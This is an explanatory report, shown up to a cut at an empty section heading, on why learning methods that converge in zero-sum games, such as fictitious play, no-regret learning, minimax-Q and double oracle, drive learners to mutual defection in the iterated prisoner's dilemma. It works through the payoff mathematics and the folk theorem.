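# Why learning methods that work in zero-sum games lead to mutual defection in general-sum games

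## The games, the strategies and the naive learner

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. One branch, shared with computer science, studies where players end up if they start with arbitrary strategies and keep adjusting them to earn more. Some learning procedures provably approach optimal play when two players have directly opposed interests, but the same procedures often lead to an outcome that is bad for everyone when the players could also gain or lose together. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two learners usually end up defecting against each other permanently if each treats the other's strategy as fixed.

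### Two games

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's complete rule for choosing actions. It may involve chance, in which case players compare average payoffs. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. This report calls the other player the "co-player" rather than the "opponent" because the two may have interests in common. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, introduced what is now called a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

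An equilibrium under that definition need not be good for any player. How good it is must be judged separately, usually by welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In matching pennies, one of the smallest examples, each player shows a coin, and player 1 wins if the coins match. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

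| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Player 1: tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability $q$. Player 1 then earns an average of $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ from heads and $1-2q$ from tails, so the best response is heads if $q>1/2$ and tails if $q<1/2$. At $q=1/2$, every choice does equally well. By the same calculation for player 2, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time, which earns each of them 0 on average. Welfare is 0 in every cell, so a player who learns badly transfers payoff to the other without reducing their total.

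General-sum games drop the requirement that payoffs add up to a constant. In the prisoner's dilemma each player chooses to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). These are the payoffs that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave their learning agents:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1: D | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

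Player 1 earns 1 more by defecting, whatever player 2 does. Defecting earns 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of −3 against a defector. The same holds for player 2, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. Its welfare of −4 is the lowest in the table, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −3 for each outcome where only one player defects. A game where each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse when everyone does, is a social dilemma.

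In early 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the players did not settle into the constant defection that equilibrium theory prescribes.

### The same dilemma as a donation

The table above has a second description, which makes most calculations easier. In a donation game, as LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, set it out, a player who cooperates pays a cost $c$ and thereby gives the co-player a benefit $b$, which is larger than $c$. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. Take $c=1$ and $b=2$, and subtract 2 from every payoff:

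- both cooperate: $2-1-2=-1$ each
- one cooperates alone: $0-1-2=-3$ for the cooperator and $2-0-2=0$ for the defector
- both defect: $0-0-2=-2$ each

That reproduces the table. Subtracting the same number everywhere changes no comparison between strategies, so it changes no best response and no equilibrium.

Only some prisoner's dilemmas split up like this. In the usual notation, $R$ is the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting on a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. Every prisoner's dilemma has $T>R>P>S$, but a donation game also needs $R+P=T+S$. The payoffs here meet that condition, since $-1-2=0-3$. The popular textbook values 5, 3, 1 and 0 do not, because $3+1$ is not equal to $5+0$.

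The extra condition means that only the amount of cooperation counts, and who cooperated in the same round as whom drops out. If player 1 cooperates in a share $x$ of rounds and the co-player in a share $y$, player 1's average payoff is

$$2y-x-2,$$

and welfare is $x+y-4$. A little more cooperation by player 1 costs player 1 one unit, brings the co-player two, and so raises welfare by one. The whole dilemma sits in those three numbers.

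### Repetition and memory

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly and can react to past moves. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of future payoffs, so a payoff $t$ rounds ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ before it is added to the total. Equivalently, $\gamma$ can be read as the chance that the game continues after each round. Foerster and colleagues used 0.96, which under this second reading means the game lasts 25 rounds on average. Multiplying the total by $1-\gamma$ converts it to a payoff per round, so permanent cooperation is worth −1 and permanent defection −2, as in the table.

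The open end matters because if both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in the round before then can't lead to cooperation in the last, so neither has a reason to cooperate there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A strategy for the repeated game could depend on the entire history of play, which is an unmanageably large set of possibilities. Much of the research therefore restricts players to memory-one strategies, which depend only on what both players did in the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating describe such a strategy completely: one for the opening round and one for each of the four outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. Four memory-one strategies come up constantly, and all of them use only the probabilities 1 (written C) and 0 (written D):

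| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Pavlov | C | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the co-player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then always defects. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move last round and otherwise defects. It is also called win-stay, lose-shift because it repeats its move after a good payoff (−1 or 0) and switches after a bad one (−2 or −3).

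Two players who use the same one of the last three strategies cooperate throughout if neither makes a mistake. After one accidental defection, the outcome depends on which strategy they use. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting on each other indefinitely, for an average of −1.5 each. Two grim-trigger players never cooperate again. Two Pavlov players both defect for one round and then return to cooperation.

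(Notation varies between papers. LaPorte and colleagues leave out the first-round move, because they study endless games without discounting, where the opening usually washes out of the average. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, list the outcomes in the reverse order, from DD to CC, so that their Pavlov reads C, D, D, C and their grim trigger D, D, D, C.)

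Memory-one strategies have another attraction, which is that the payoff of any pair follows from a formula. Suppose the last outcome was CD. Player 1 now cooperates with probability $p_{CD}$. Player 2 saw the same round as DC, and cooperates with probability $p'_{DC}$. Both cooperate, then, with probability $p_{CD}\,p'_{DC}$. Working out every such case gives a 4-by-4 matrix $M$ of the chances of moving from one outcome to the next. With $s$ for the probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round and $r=(-1,-3,0,-2)$ for player 1's payoffs in them, player 1's discounted payoff per round is

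$$V^1=(1-\gamma)\,s\,(I-\gamma M)^{-1}r,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A learner in a simulation can thus know exactly what a change of strategy would earn, with no sampling error to blame for a bad result.

### The naive learner

A naive learner improves its own payoff while treating the co-player's current strategy as fixed. Write $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ for the two players' strategies (five probabilities each, in the memory-one case) and $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ for what player 1 earns when they meet. Foerster and colleagues give the naive rule in two forms. A learner able to search all its strategies replaces the present one with a full best response:

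$$\theta^1_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

A learner that knows only how its payoff changes in the neighbourhood of its present strategy takes a small step uphill, of a size set by $\delta$:

$$\theta^1_{\text{new}}=\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1$ is the direction in which player 1's payoff rises fastest. Neural networks learn by taking steps along such a gradient, which is usually estimated from sampled play.

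Both formulas hold $\theta^2$ fixed. But player 2 is also updating $\theta^2$ by the same calculation, and that update depends on how player 1 now plays. Neither formula has a term for this dependence.

The single-round game is the simplest illustration of the rule. If the players cooperate with probabilities $x$ and $y$, player 1 earns $2y-x-2$. The slope in $x$ is −1 for every $y$, so the best responder immediately sets $x=0$. The gradient learner, starting at $x=0.5$ with a step size of 0.1, reaches $x=0$ in five updates. The co-player does the same, so both players defect and earn −2 each.

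In the repeated game, the naive learner is less short-sighted than this suggests, because it holds the co-player's strategy fixed, and a strategy includes reactions. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, work this out for players who respond only to the co-player's last move. Let $r_2$ be the co-player's probability of cooperating after player 1 cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after player 1 defects. (Tit-for-tat has $r_2=1$, while always defecting and always cooperating both have $r_2=0$.) If player 1 cooperates more often, the co-player's long-run rate of cooperation rises by $r_2$ times as much. Each extra unit of cooperation therefore lowers player 1's payoff by $c$ directly and raises it by $br_2$ through the co-player's response. With $b=2$ and $c=1$, player 1's gradient points towards more cooperation when $r_2$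 is above one half and towards less when it is below.

A naive learner learns to cooperate with a co-player that always plays tit-for-tat, because it takes into account that defecting will be punished in the next round. It doesn't take into account the possibility that the co-player's strategy will change over time, partly in response to the learner's own actions.

Self-play, which trains an agent against current or past copies of itself, does not remove the dilemma for a naive learner. In the single-round game, two copies that each cooperate with probability $x$ earn $2x-x-2=x-2$ each. This payoff rises with $x$, so a learner that took the copying into account would reach full cooperation. The naive update varies the agent's own $x$ while holding the copy's fixed, so the derivative is again −1. LaPorte and colleagues' equation for evolving populations has the same structure. They differentiate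 the payoff of strategy $p$ against strategy $p'$ with respect to $p$ alone, then set the two strategies equal.

### Cooperation as an equilibrium that learners miss

This is surprising because mutual defection, the only equilibrium of the single round, is not the only equilibrium of the repeated game. Against tit-for-tat, permanent cooperation earns −1 per round. Permanent defection earns 0 once and −2 from then on, a discounted average of $-2\gamma$ per round. Cooperation therefore does at least as well whenever $\gamma$ is at least one half, and comparing it with alternating between the two moves gives the same threshold. At $\gamma = 0.96$, cooperation earns −1 per round and defection earns −1.92. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium, and the same calculation shows that two grim-trigger players are too. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at every discount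 factor, because cooperating with such a co-player lowers a player's payoff by 1 in that round and brings no later gain.

Pavlov narrowly fails to be an equilibrium with these payoffs. A single defection against a Pavlov player gains 1 now and loses 1 in the following round of mutual defection, and the later loss is discounted slightly. Raising the benefit from 2 to 3 doubles the loss, which makes Pavlov an equilibrium for any $\gamma$ of at least one half.

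Tit-for-tat has a weakness when players sometimes move at random, as learning programs do to explore. Meylahn and Schäfer list three possible equilibria for strategies with a one-round memory under these conditions: both players always defect, both use grim trigger, or both use Pavlov. The donation form shows why tit-for-tat is not among them. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat player means giving up 1 now and gaining 2 in the next round, whatever happened in the previous round. A patient player should therefore cooperate even after the co-player defects by accident, when tit-for-tat would retaliate.

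Even so, many cooperative equilibria exist, by a result known as the folk theorem. Wolfe and Plotkin point out that equilibrium analysis alone cannot predict which equilibrium a group of learners will reach.

LaPorte and colleagues computed which way the gradient moves each of 6,561 evenly spaced memory-one strategies when it plays against itself. All four cooperation probabilities were falling at 3,269 of them (about half) and rising at 1,424 (just over a fifth), even though a cooperator in this game gives up only a tenth of what the other player gains, compared with half in the payoff table above. Foerster and colleagues used that table with a discount factor of 0.96, well above the minimum at which tit-for-tat is an equilibrium. They started pairs of naive learners from random strategies and gave them exact gradients, and the learners came to defect with high probability.

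## What the zero-sum guarantees say, and what remains of them in general-sum games

Naive learners often miss the cooperative equilibria of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In two-player zero-sum games, equally naive learners provably approach equilibrium, and each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. In general-sum games, one step of the convergence proof can fail, and an equilibrium may not be worth reaching, though only the second problem matters in the prisoner's dilemma.

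### Why any zero-sum equilibrium will do

Let $u(x,y)$ be player 1's average payoff when the players use the mixed strategies $x$ and $y$, so that player 2 earns $-u(x,y)$. By choosing the strategy with the best worst case, player 1 can secure $\max_x\min_y u(x,y)$ against anybody. Player 2 can likewise hold player 1 down to $\min_y\max_x u(x,y)$. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that the two amounts are equal:

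$$\max_x\min_y u(x,y)=\min_y\max_x u(x,y)=v.$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game. In matching pennies it is 0, and either player can secure it by showing heads half the time.

Now suppose that $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ are both equilibria. Then

$$u(x,y)\;\ge\;u(x',y)\;\ge\;u(x',y').$$

The left inequality holds because $x$ is a best response to $y$, and the right one because $y'$ is the reply to $x'$ that minimizes player 1's payoff. Exchanging the two equilibria gives the same chain in the other direction, so all these payoffs are equal. Player 1 therefore gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, and still gets it if the players take their strategies from different equilibria. So the players don't need to agree on an equilibrium. A learner that reaches any equilibrium can guarantee itself $v$, and no strategy guarantees more.

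### Four learning methods

The oldest method is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed at the Rand Corporation in 1949. In every round, each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past moves as a fixed mixed strategy and plays a best response to it.

Suppose two players of matching pennies both start with heads, and each repeats its last move when heads and tails look equally good. They play heads–heads for 1 round, heads–tails for 2, tails–tails for 4, tails–heads for 6, heads–heads for 8, and so on, with each later stretch two rounds longer than the one before. Play never settles, but each player's overall share of heads approaches one half. When a stretch ends at round $t$, the share farther from one half is off by roughly $1/\sqrt t$.

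Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the frequencies of fictitious play lead to the value of every finite two-player zero-sum game. The value lies between the most that player 1 could earn with a single action against player 2's average play so far and the least to which player 2 could hold player 1 with a single action against player 1's average play. Robinson showed by induction on the size of the game that the gap between these two numbers closes. If some action is never a best response during a long stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, in which the total gap, before averaging, grows slowly by the induction hypothesis. If every action is a best response at some point in the stretch, the total gap is at most a constant times the length of that stretch, however long the players had played before, so it becomes negligible when divided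 by the total number of rounds.

Fictitious play can converge very slowly. According to *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025), the classical proof implies only that the error shrinks like $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ when the players have $m$ and $n$ actions. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was $t^{-1/2}$. Wang refuted this with a game of ten actions per player in which the error shrinks no faster than $t^{-1/3}$, so reducing it tenfold takes about a thousand times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) extends the result to arbitrarily slow polynomial rates.

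Fictitious play also offers little protection against an opponent who does something else. It is a predictable rule, so in matching pennies an opponent who knows it can win every round. No-regret learning removes this weakness. After $T$ rounds, player 1's average regret is

$$\max_a\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T u_1(a,y_t)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T u_1(x_t,y_t),$$

the amount by which its best single action $a$ would have beaten its actual play against the same moves. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret goes to zero (or below) whatever the opponent does. Multiplicative weights is a simple example. The learner gives each action a weight, multiplies that weight after every round by $e^{\eta\cdot\text{payoff}}$, using the payoff that the action would have earned, and chooses actions in proportion to their weights.

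*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) treats this rule as one of a family of rules that maximise past payoff minus a penalty for playing too predictably. Removing the penalty gives fictitious play. With the penalty and step sizes that shrink over time, average regret falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

In a game whose state changes during play, such as football, a learner needs to look ahead. Q-learning, a standard method for a single learner, stores an estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each state. After every move it adjusts the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) adapts Q-learning to two players with opposed interests. The adapted method, minimax-Q, stores an estimate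 for each pair of actions, the learner's and the opponent's. In each state these estimates form a small zero-sum game, and minimax-Q updates its estimates using the value of the next state's game instead of the value of the best action there.

Littman tested minimax-Q and ordinary Q-learning on a simplified soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid. He trained each policy for a million steps, froze it, and trained a new learner to beat it. The two Q-learning policies won no games against these challengers, while the two minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5%. An optimal policy would have broken even, so minimax-Q had not yet converged. The Q-learning policies failed largely because Q-learning is designed to find deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. One Q-learning policy had nevertheless won 76.3% of its games against a hand-written opponent, compared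 with 53.7% for the better minimax-Q policy, so a good record against one opponent is weak evidence of how a policy will do against its worst-case opponent.

The double-oracle method is for games with too many strategies to list. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the loop:

1. Give each player a few strategies and compute the payoffs between them.
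2. Find an equilibrium of this restricted game.
3. For each player, find a best response to that equilibrium among all the strategies of the full game, and add it to the player's list.
4. Repeat until no best response improves on what the players already have.

When the loop stops, no strategy in the full game beats the restricted game's equilibrium, so that equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. In the worst case, as in rock-paper-scissors, the loop has to list every strategy.

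Lanctot and colleagues' method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), replaces the exact steps with approximations. It trains neural networks by reinforcement learning to approximate best responses, estimates payoffs from simulated matches, and lets the user choose how to weight the strategies found so far. If each new network trains only against the opponent's most recent finished network, PSRO becomes repeated best response. If it trains against the network that the opponent is still training, PSRO becomes independent learning. If it trains against an even mixture of all the opponent's earlier networks, PSRO becomes a form of fictitious play.

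### From low regret to equilibrium

Low regret leads to equilibrium by a short argument. Suppose that two players have each kept their average regret to at most $e$ over $T$ rounds. Write $A_1$ and $A_2$ for their average payoffs during play, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for their average strategies. An action's average payoff against $y_1,\dots,y_T$ equals its payoff against $\bar y$, so the two regret bounds become

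$$\max_a u_1(a,\bar y)\le A_1+e,\qquad \max_b u_2(\bar x,b)\le A_2+e.$$

Let $G_1$ be what player 1 would gain by abandoning $\bar x$ for a best response to $\bar y$, and define $G_2$ in the same way for player 2. Adding the two inequalities and subtracting the players' payoffs at $(\bar x,\bar y)$ from both sides gives

$$G_1+G_2\;\le\;2e+\underbrace{\big[A_1+A_2-u_1(\bar x,\bar y)-u_2(\bar x,\bar y)\big]}_{\text{zero-sum assumption: this equals }0}.$$

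The bracket is the welfare during play minus the welfare that the average strategies would produce. In a zero-sum game both are 0. Neither gain can be negative, so each is at most $2e$, and the average strategies are within $2e$ of an equilibrium. The same inequalities show that each player's earnings during learning were within $e$ of its equilibrium payoff.

The result concerns only averages. If each player in matching pennies best-responds to the other's last move, play cycles through heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails and tails–heads. Each player shows heads half the time, but an opponent who noticed the pattern would beat either of them every round.

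Gradient play does no better. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two players' probabilities of heads minus one half. Player 1's payoff is $4XY$, so a gradient step of size $\delta$ changes $X$ by $4\delta Y$ and $Y$ by $-4\delta X$. In the limit as $\delta$ goes to zero, the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. With any fixed step size, each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+16\delta^2}$, an increase of about 8% for $\delta=0.1$, until a probability reaches 0 or 1.

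Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied their whole family of no-regret rules in continuous time. They proved that in zero-sum games with an equilibrium where every player mixes over all their actions, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different penalties. A player who wants the benefit of the theorem must therefore play the average strategy instead of the latest one, or use one of the modified gradient methods whose latest strategies converge in zero-sum games.

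### What is left without the zero-sum assumption

In a general-sum game the bracket can be positive. Suppose two friends want to meet at either a concert or a play. Both get nothing if they miss each other. Meeting at the concert gives the first friend 2 and the second 1, and meeting at the play gives the first 1 and the second 2. If they alternate between the two events, each gets 1.5 on average. If either friend had always gone to their favourite event while the other still alternated, that friend would have averaged only 1, so neither has any regret.

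But each friend's average strategy is to attend each event half the time. Two people who did this independently would miss each other half the time and earn 0.75 each on average, and either could earn 1 by always choosing their favourite. So the average strategies are not an equilibrium, even though regret was below zero. The friends did well because their choices were correlated, and averaging each player's choices separately discards the correlation.

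Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, notes that as every player's average regret vanishes, the record of play in general-sum games still comes arbitrarily close to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint outcomes in which no player would earn more, on average, by committing beforehand to one fixed action while the others' moves stayed as they were. The set includes every Nash equilibrium, even the worst one, and many distributions that are not Nash equilibria.

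The definition does not refer to welfare. In one of Roughgarden's examples, four drivers choose among six roads, and a driver's cost is the number of drivers on the chosen road. If they spread out, each has a cost of 1. Suppose instead that they use three of the roads in half of the rounds and the other three in the other half, always with two drivers sharing a road. Their average cost is then 1.5, even though three roads are empty in every round. Yet no driver has any regret, because always taking the same road would cost 1 in half of the rounds and an average of 2 in the other half, which is also 1.5 overall.

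A coarse correlated equilibrium can even put positive probability only on strictly dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the co-player does. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite this result from Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk. It is possible because a player with several dominated actions may use each of them at a fairly good moment, and would lose that timing by committing to any single action. This cannot happen when a player has only one dominated action and one alternative, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

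### The prisoner's dilemma

In the donation form of the dilemma, defecting gains a player exactly 1 whatever the co-player does, and player 1 earns $2\bar y-\bar x-2$ on average if the players cooperate in shares $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ of the rounds. Always defecting would have earned $2\bar y-2$ against the same moves, and always cooperating would have earned 1 less than that. Player 1's average regret is therefore

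$$(2\bar y-2)-(2\bar y-\bar x-2)=\bar x.$$

In this game, a player's average regret equals the share of rounds in which it cooperates. If both players have average regret of at most $e$, welfare is therefore at most $-4+2e$. At $e=0.01$ that is −3.98, compared with −2 under mutual cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma that is not a donation game, the gain from defecting depends on the other player's action, and the rate of cooperation is at most $e$ divided by the smallest gain.

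The bracket in the earlier proof is zero here too. Welfare is $x+y-4$, a sum with a separate term for each player, so correlation between their moves doesn't affect it. The theorem holds unchanged for this game, so two players with low regret do end up close to an equilibrium, but the only equilibrium has the lowest welfare in the table.

All four methods get there when the players meet repeatedly but treat every round as a separate game:

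| Method | What happens in the one-shot dilemma |
|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Defection is the best response to every set of counts, so players defect from their first best response onwards. |
| Multiplicative weights, $\eta=0.1$, even odds at the start | The chance of cooperating after $t$ rounds is $1/(1+e^{0.1t})$. It is below 1% by round 50, and a player cooperates about seven times in all. |
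| Minimax-Q | Cooperating earns −3 in the worst case and defecting −2, so a learner with accurate estimates defects. |
| Double oracle, starting with cooperation only | The best response is to defect. Once both players have added it, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the restricted game and the loop stops. |

Minimax-Q would defect even if its states recorded the last round. Its worst case is a co-player who defects forever, whatever the history, and cooperating with that co-player only lowers its payoff. Littman remarks that the zero-sum setting leaves out phenomena such as cooperation. The regret bound applies against every co-player, including tit-for-tat, because ordinary regret holds the co-player's moves fixed. Policy regret counts the co-player's reactions, so the same bound need not hold for it.

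### Failing to converge, and converging to something bad

Learning in general-sum games can go wrong in three separate ways, and the one-shot dilemma is an example of only one of them.

Sometimes the learners never reach an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half each for a tie, payoffs always add up to 1, and the averages of fictitious play converge. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that they need not converge in what amounts to the same game with 0 for a tie. The players cycle through the six outcomes that are not ties, staying at each for longer and longer, in proportion to the time already played, so the averages keep swinging. This is better for the players than the equilibrium. Their payoffs total 1 in every round because they avoid ties, whereas random play, the equilibrium, gives them a total of two thirds on average.

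Later results cover whole classes of learning rules. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that certain rules cannot lead to Nash equilibrium in every game if each player adjusts without using the others' payoffs. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) dropped that restriction and considered every rule that sets the players' next strategies from their current ones alone, without randomness or memory. They found a game with three actions per player in which no such rule leads to equilibrium from every starting point. The equilibria of this game form a closed loop in the space of strategies, which has no holes, and by a topological argument, a loop cannot attract every point of such a space. For related games, they showed that these rules also fail to reach any approximate equilibrium with an error up to about 0.09, when payoffs run from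 0 to 1.

These impossibility theorems have limits. Milionis and colleagues point out that rules with an element of chance can reach approximate equilibria. They also point out that a suitable deterministic rule exists outside degenerate games like theirs, though their construction takes exponential time unless a standard conjecture about the difficulty of finding equilibria is false. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that no computationally easy rule can work for every game unless that same assumption is false. According to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), players who best-respond but sometimes keep their current action almost surely reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, in all but a tiny fraction of the many-player games that have one. Fictitious play also converges in two-by-two games under a particular tie-breaking rule, according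 to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026).

Learners that do converge may still reach a worse equilibrium when a game has several. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, for a payoff of 4 each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 regardless of what the other does, and one who goes after the stag alone gets 0. The game has one equilibrium where both hunt stag and another where both hunt hare. If the hunters choose stag with probabilities $x$ and $y$, their gradients are $4y-3$ and $4x-3$. Two learners taking small gradient steps reach the stag equilibrium if $x+y$ starts above 1.5 and the hare equilibrium if it starts below. If the starting probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, seven in eight pairs reach the hare equilibrium, where their total payoff is 6 instead of 8.

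PSRO has the same problem of choosing among equilibria. Lanctot and colleagues warn that in general-sum games, policies trained to respond to equilibrium strategies overfit to one particular equilibrium. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that PSRO theory had focused on two-player zero-sum games and that its guarantees do not hold beyond them. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) presents a later version of PSRO that weights the strategies using correlated and coarse correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria.

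In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the learners converge quickly, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. An algorithm that finds equilibria faster or more reliably would therefore only bring mutual defection sooner. When the game is repeated and the learners remember past play, cooperative equilibria exist alongside mutual defection, which adds the stag hunt's difficulty of having more than one equilibrium.

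### Where selfish learning does less harm

Low regret can be good or bad for welfare, depending on the game. The price of anarchy of a game is the total cost in its worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Roughgarden showed that many upper bounds on this ratio also apply to no-regret learners, even if they never reach a Nash equilibrium.

His condition limits how much the players' choices can hurt one another. Let $C(s)$ be the total cost of an outcome $s$, and let $s^*$ be the best outcome. Now let each player $i$ in turn switch alone to its part in the best outcome, $s^*_i$, while the others stay as they are in $s$. The game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth, with $\mu<1$, if the costs of the switching players always satisfy

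$$\sum_i C_i(s^*_i,s_{-i})\le\lambda\,C(s^*)+\mu\,C(s).$$

A player without regret has paid no more, on average, than it would have paid by playing $s^*_i$ throughout. Adding this up over the players, with $\bar C$ for the average total cost, gives $\bar C\le\lambda C(s^*)+\mu\bar C$, and hence

$$\bar C\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(s^*).$$

For traffic on roads where delay rises linearly with the number of cars, $\lambda=5/3$ and $\mu=1/3$ satisfy the condition. If drivers have no regret, their total delay is then at most 2.5 times the lowest possible. Roughgarden similarly guarantees at least half of the best possible welfare in certain auctions where bidders compete for several goods at once. He also gives games where the argument fails, including most models in which players build a network by choosing their own links. In those models, the worst coarse correlated equilibrium is strictly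 worse than the worst equilibrium without randomisation.

The donation game has no such fixed bound. If we treat the negative payoffs in the table as losses, each player loses $b$ under mutual defection and $c$ under mutual cooperation, so the ratio is $b/c$. This ratio is 2 with the payoffs used here and 10 in LaPorte and colleagues' version, and it grows without limit as cooperation becomes more valuable.

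Learners can also do better than any Nash equilibrium. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, 2011) studies a game with three players in a ring, each choosing heads or tails and trying to differ from the player before. A player gets 0 for matching, 1 for choosing heads after the other's tails, and a larger amount $M$ for choosing tails after the other's heads. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability $1/(M+1)$, and welfare is $3M/(M+1)$, which is always below 3. If the players instead learn by replicator dynamics, the continuous-time limit of multiplicative weights, they approach a cycle of six outcomes, each with a welfare of $M+1$, unless all three start with the same probability of heads. With $M=9$, welfare is 10 in each of these outcomes and 2.7 at the equilibrium.

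No-regret learning in general does not guarantee this, as Ligett and Piliouras (2011) point out. Players who repeat the worst Nash equilibrium forever also have no regret, so the good result depends on the particular learning rule and game. Learners in the ring gain because their cycle keeps them away from outcomes in which all three match. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma allows no such cycle, because mutual defection is its only coarse correlated equilibrium.

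## Why repetition does not rescue a learner that treats the other as fixed

Repetition adds cooperative equilibria to the prisoner's dilemma, but a learner still has to find one. A learner that treats its co-player as fixed usually starts from a point where every small change that raises its expected payoff moves it towards defection.

### What the folk theorem guarantees

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. James Friedman published a version in 1971. The theorem uses the lowest payoff per round that the co-player can force on a player. In the prisoner's dilemma this is −2, because a player who always defects never earns less.

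The theorem covers any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce by mixing the four outcomes, as long as each player gets more than −2. The repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those payoffs if the discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the game has no known last round, and each player sees what the other did.

The proof relies on a threat. The players follow an agreed pattern, if necessary with the help of a coin toss that both can see, and if either departs from it, both defect forever. Suppose the pattern promises a player $-2+e$ per round. A player who defects when the pattern calls for cooperation gains 1 immediately and loses $e$ in every later round, so obeying is at least as good if

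$$e\,(\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{\gamma e}{1-\gamma}\ge 1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma\ge\frac{1}{1+e}.$$

Permanent cooperation has $e=1$, which gives a threshold of one half, the same as for tit-for-tat, whose punishment is much milder.

At $\gamma=0.96$, an $e$ of about 0.04 is enough, so nearly every payoff pair that gives both players more than −2 is an equilibrium outcome. Many of these outcomes favor one player. Suppose player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates in 60% of rounds. Player 1 earns −0.6 per round and player 2 earns −1.8, but player 2 accepts this because the alternative is −2. Permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

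The theorem therefore shows that cooperative equilibria exist, along with many others, but doesn't describe a process that leads to any of them. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) likewise point out that agents trained by self-play need some memory to reward past cooperation, but that memory doesn't remove the equilibria where both always defect.

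An equilibrium of a two-player repeated game can be found in polynomial time. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) cites an algorithm by Michael Littman and Peter Stone that does this using the folk theorem's threats. But the algorithm chooses both players' strategies together, whereas a learner controls only its own.

### A known last round

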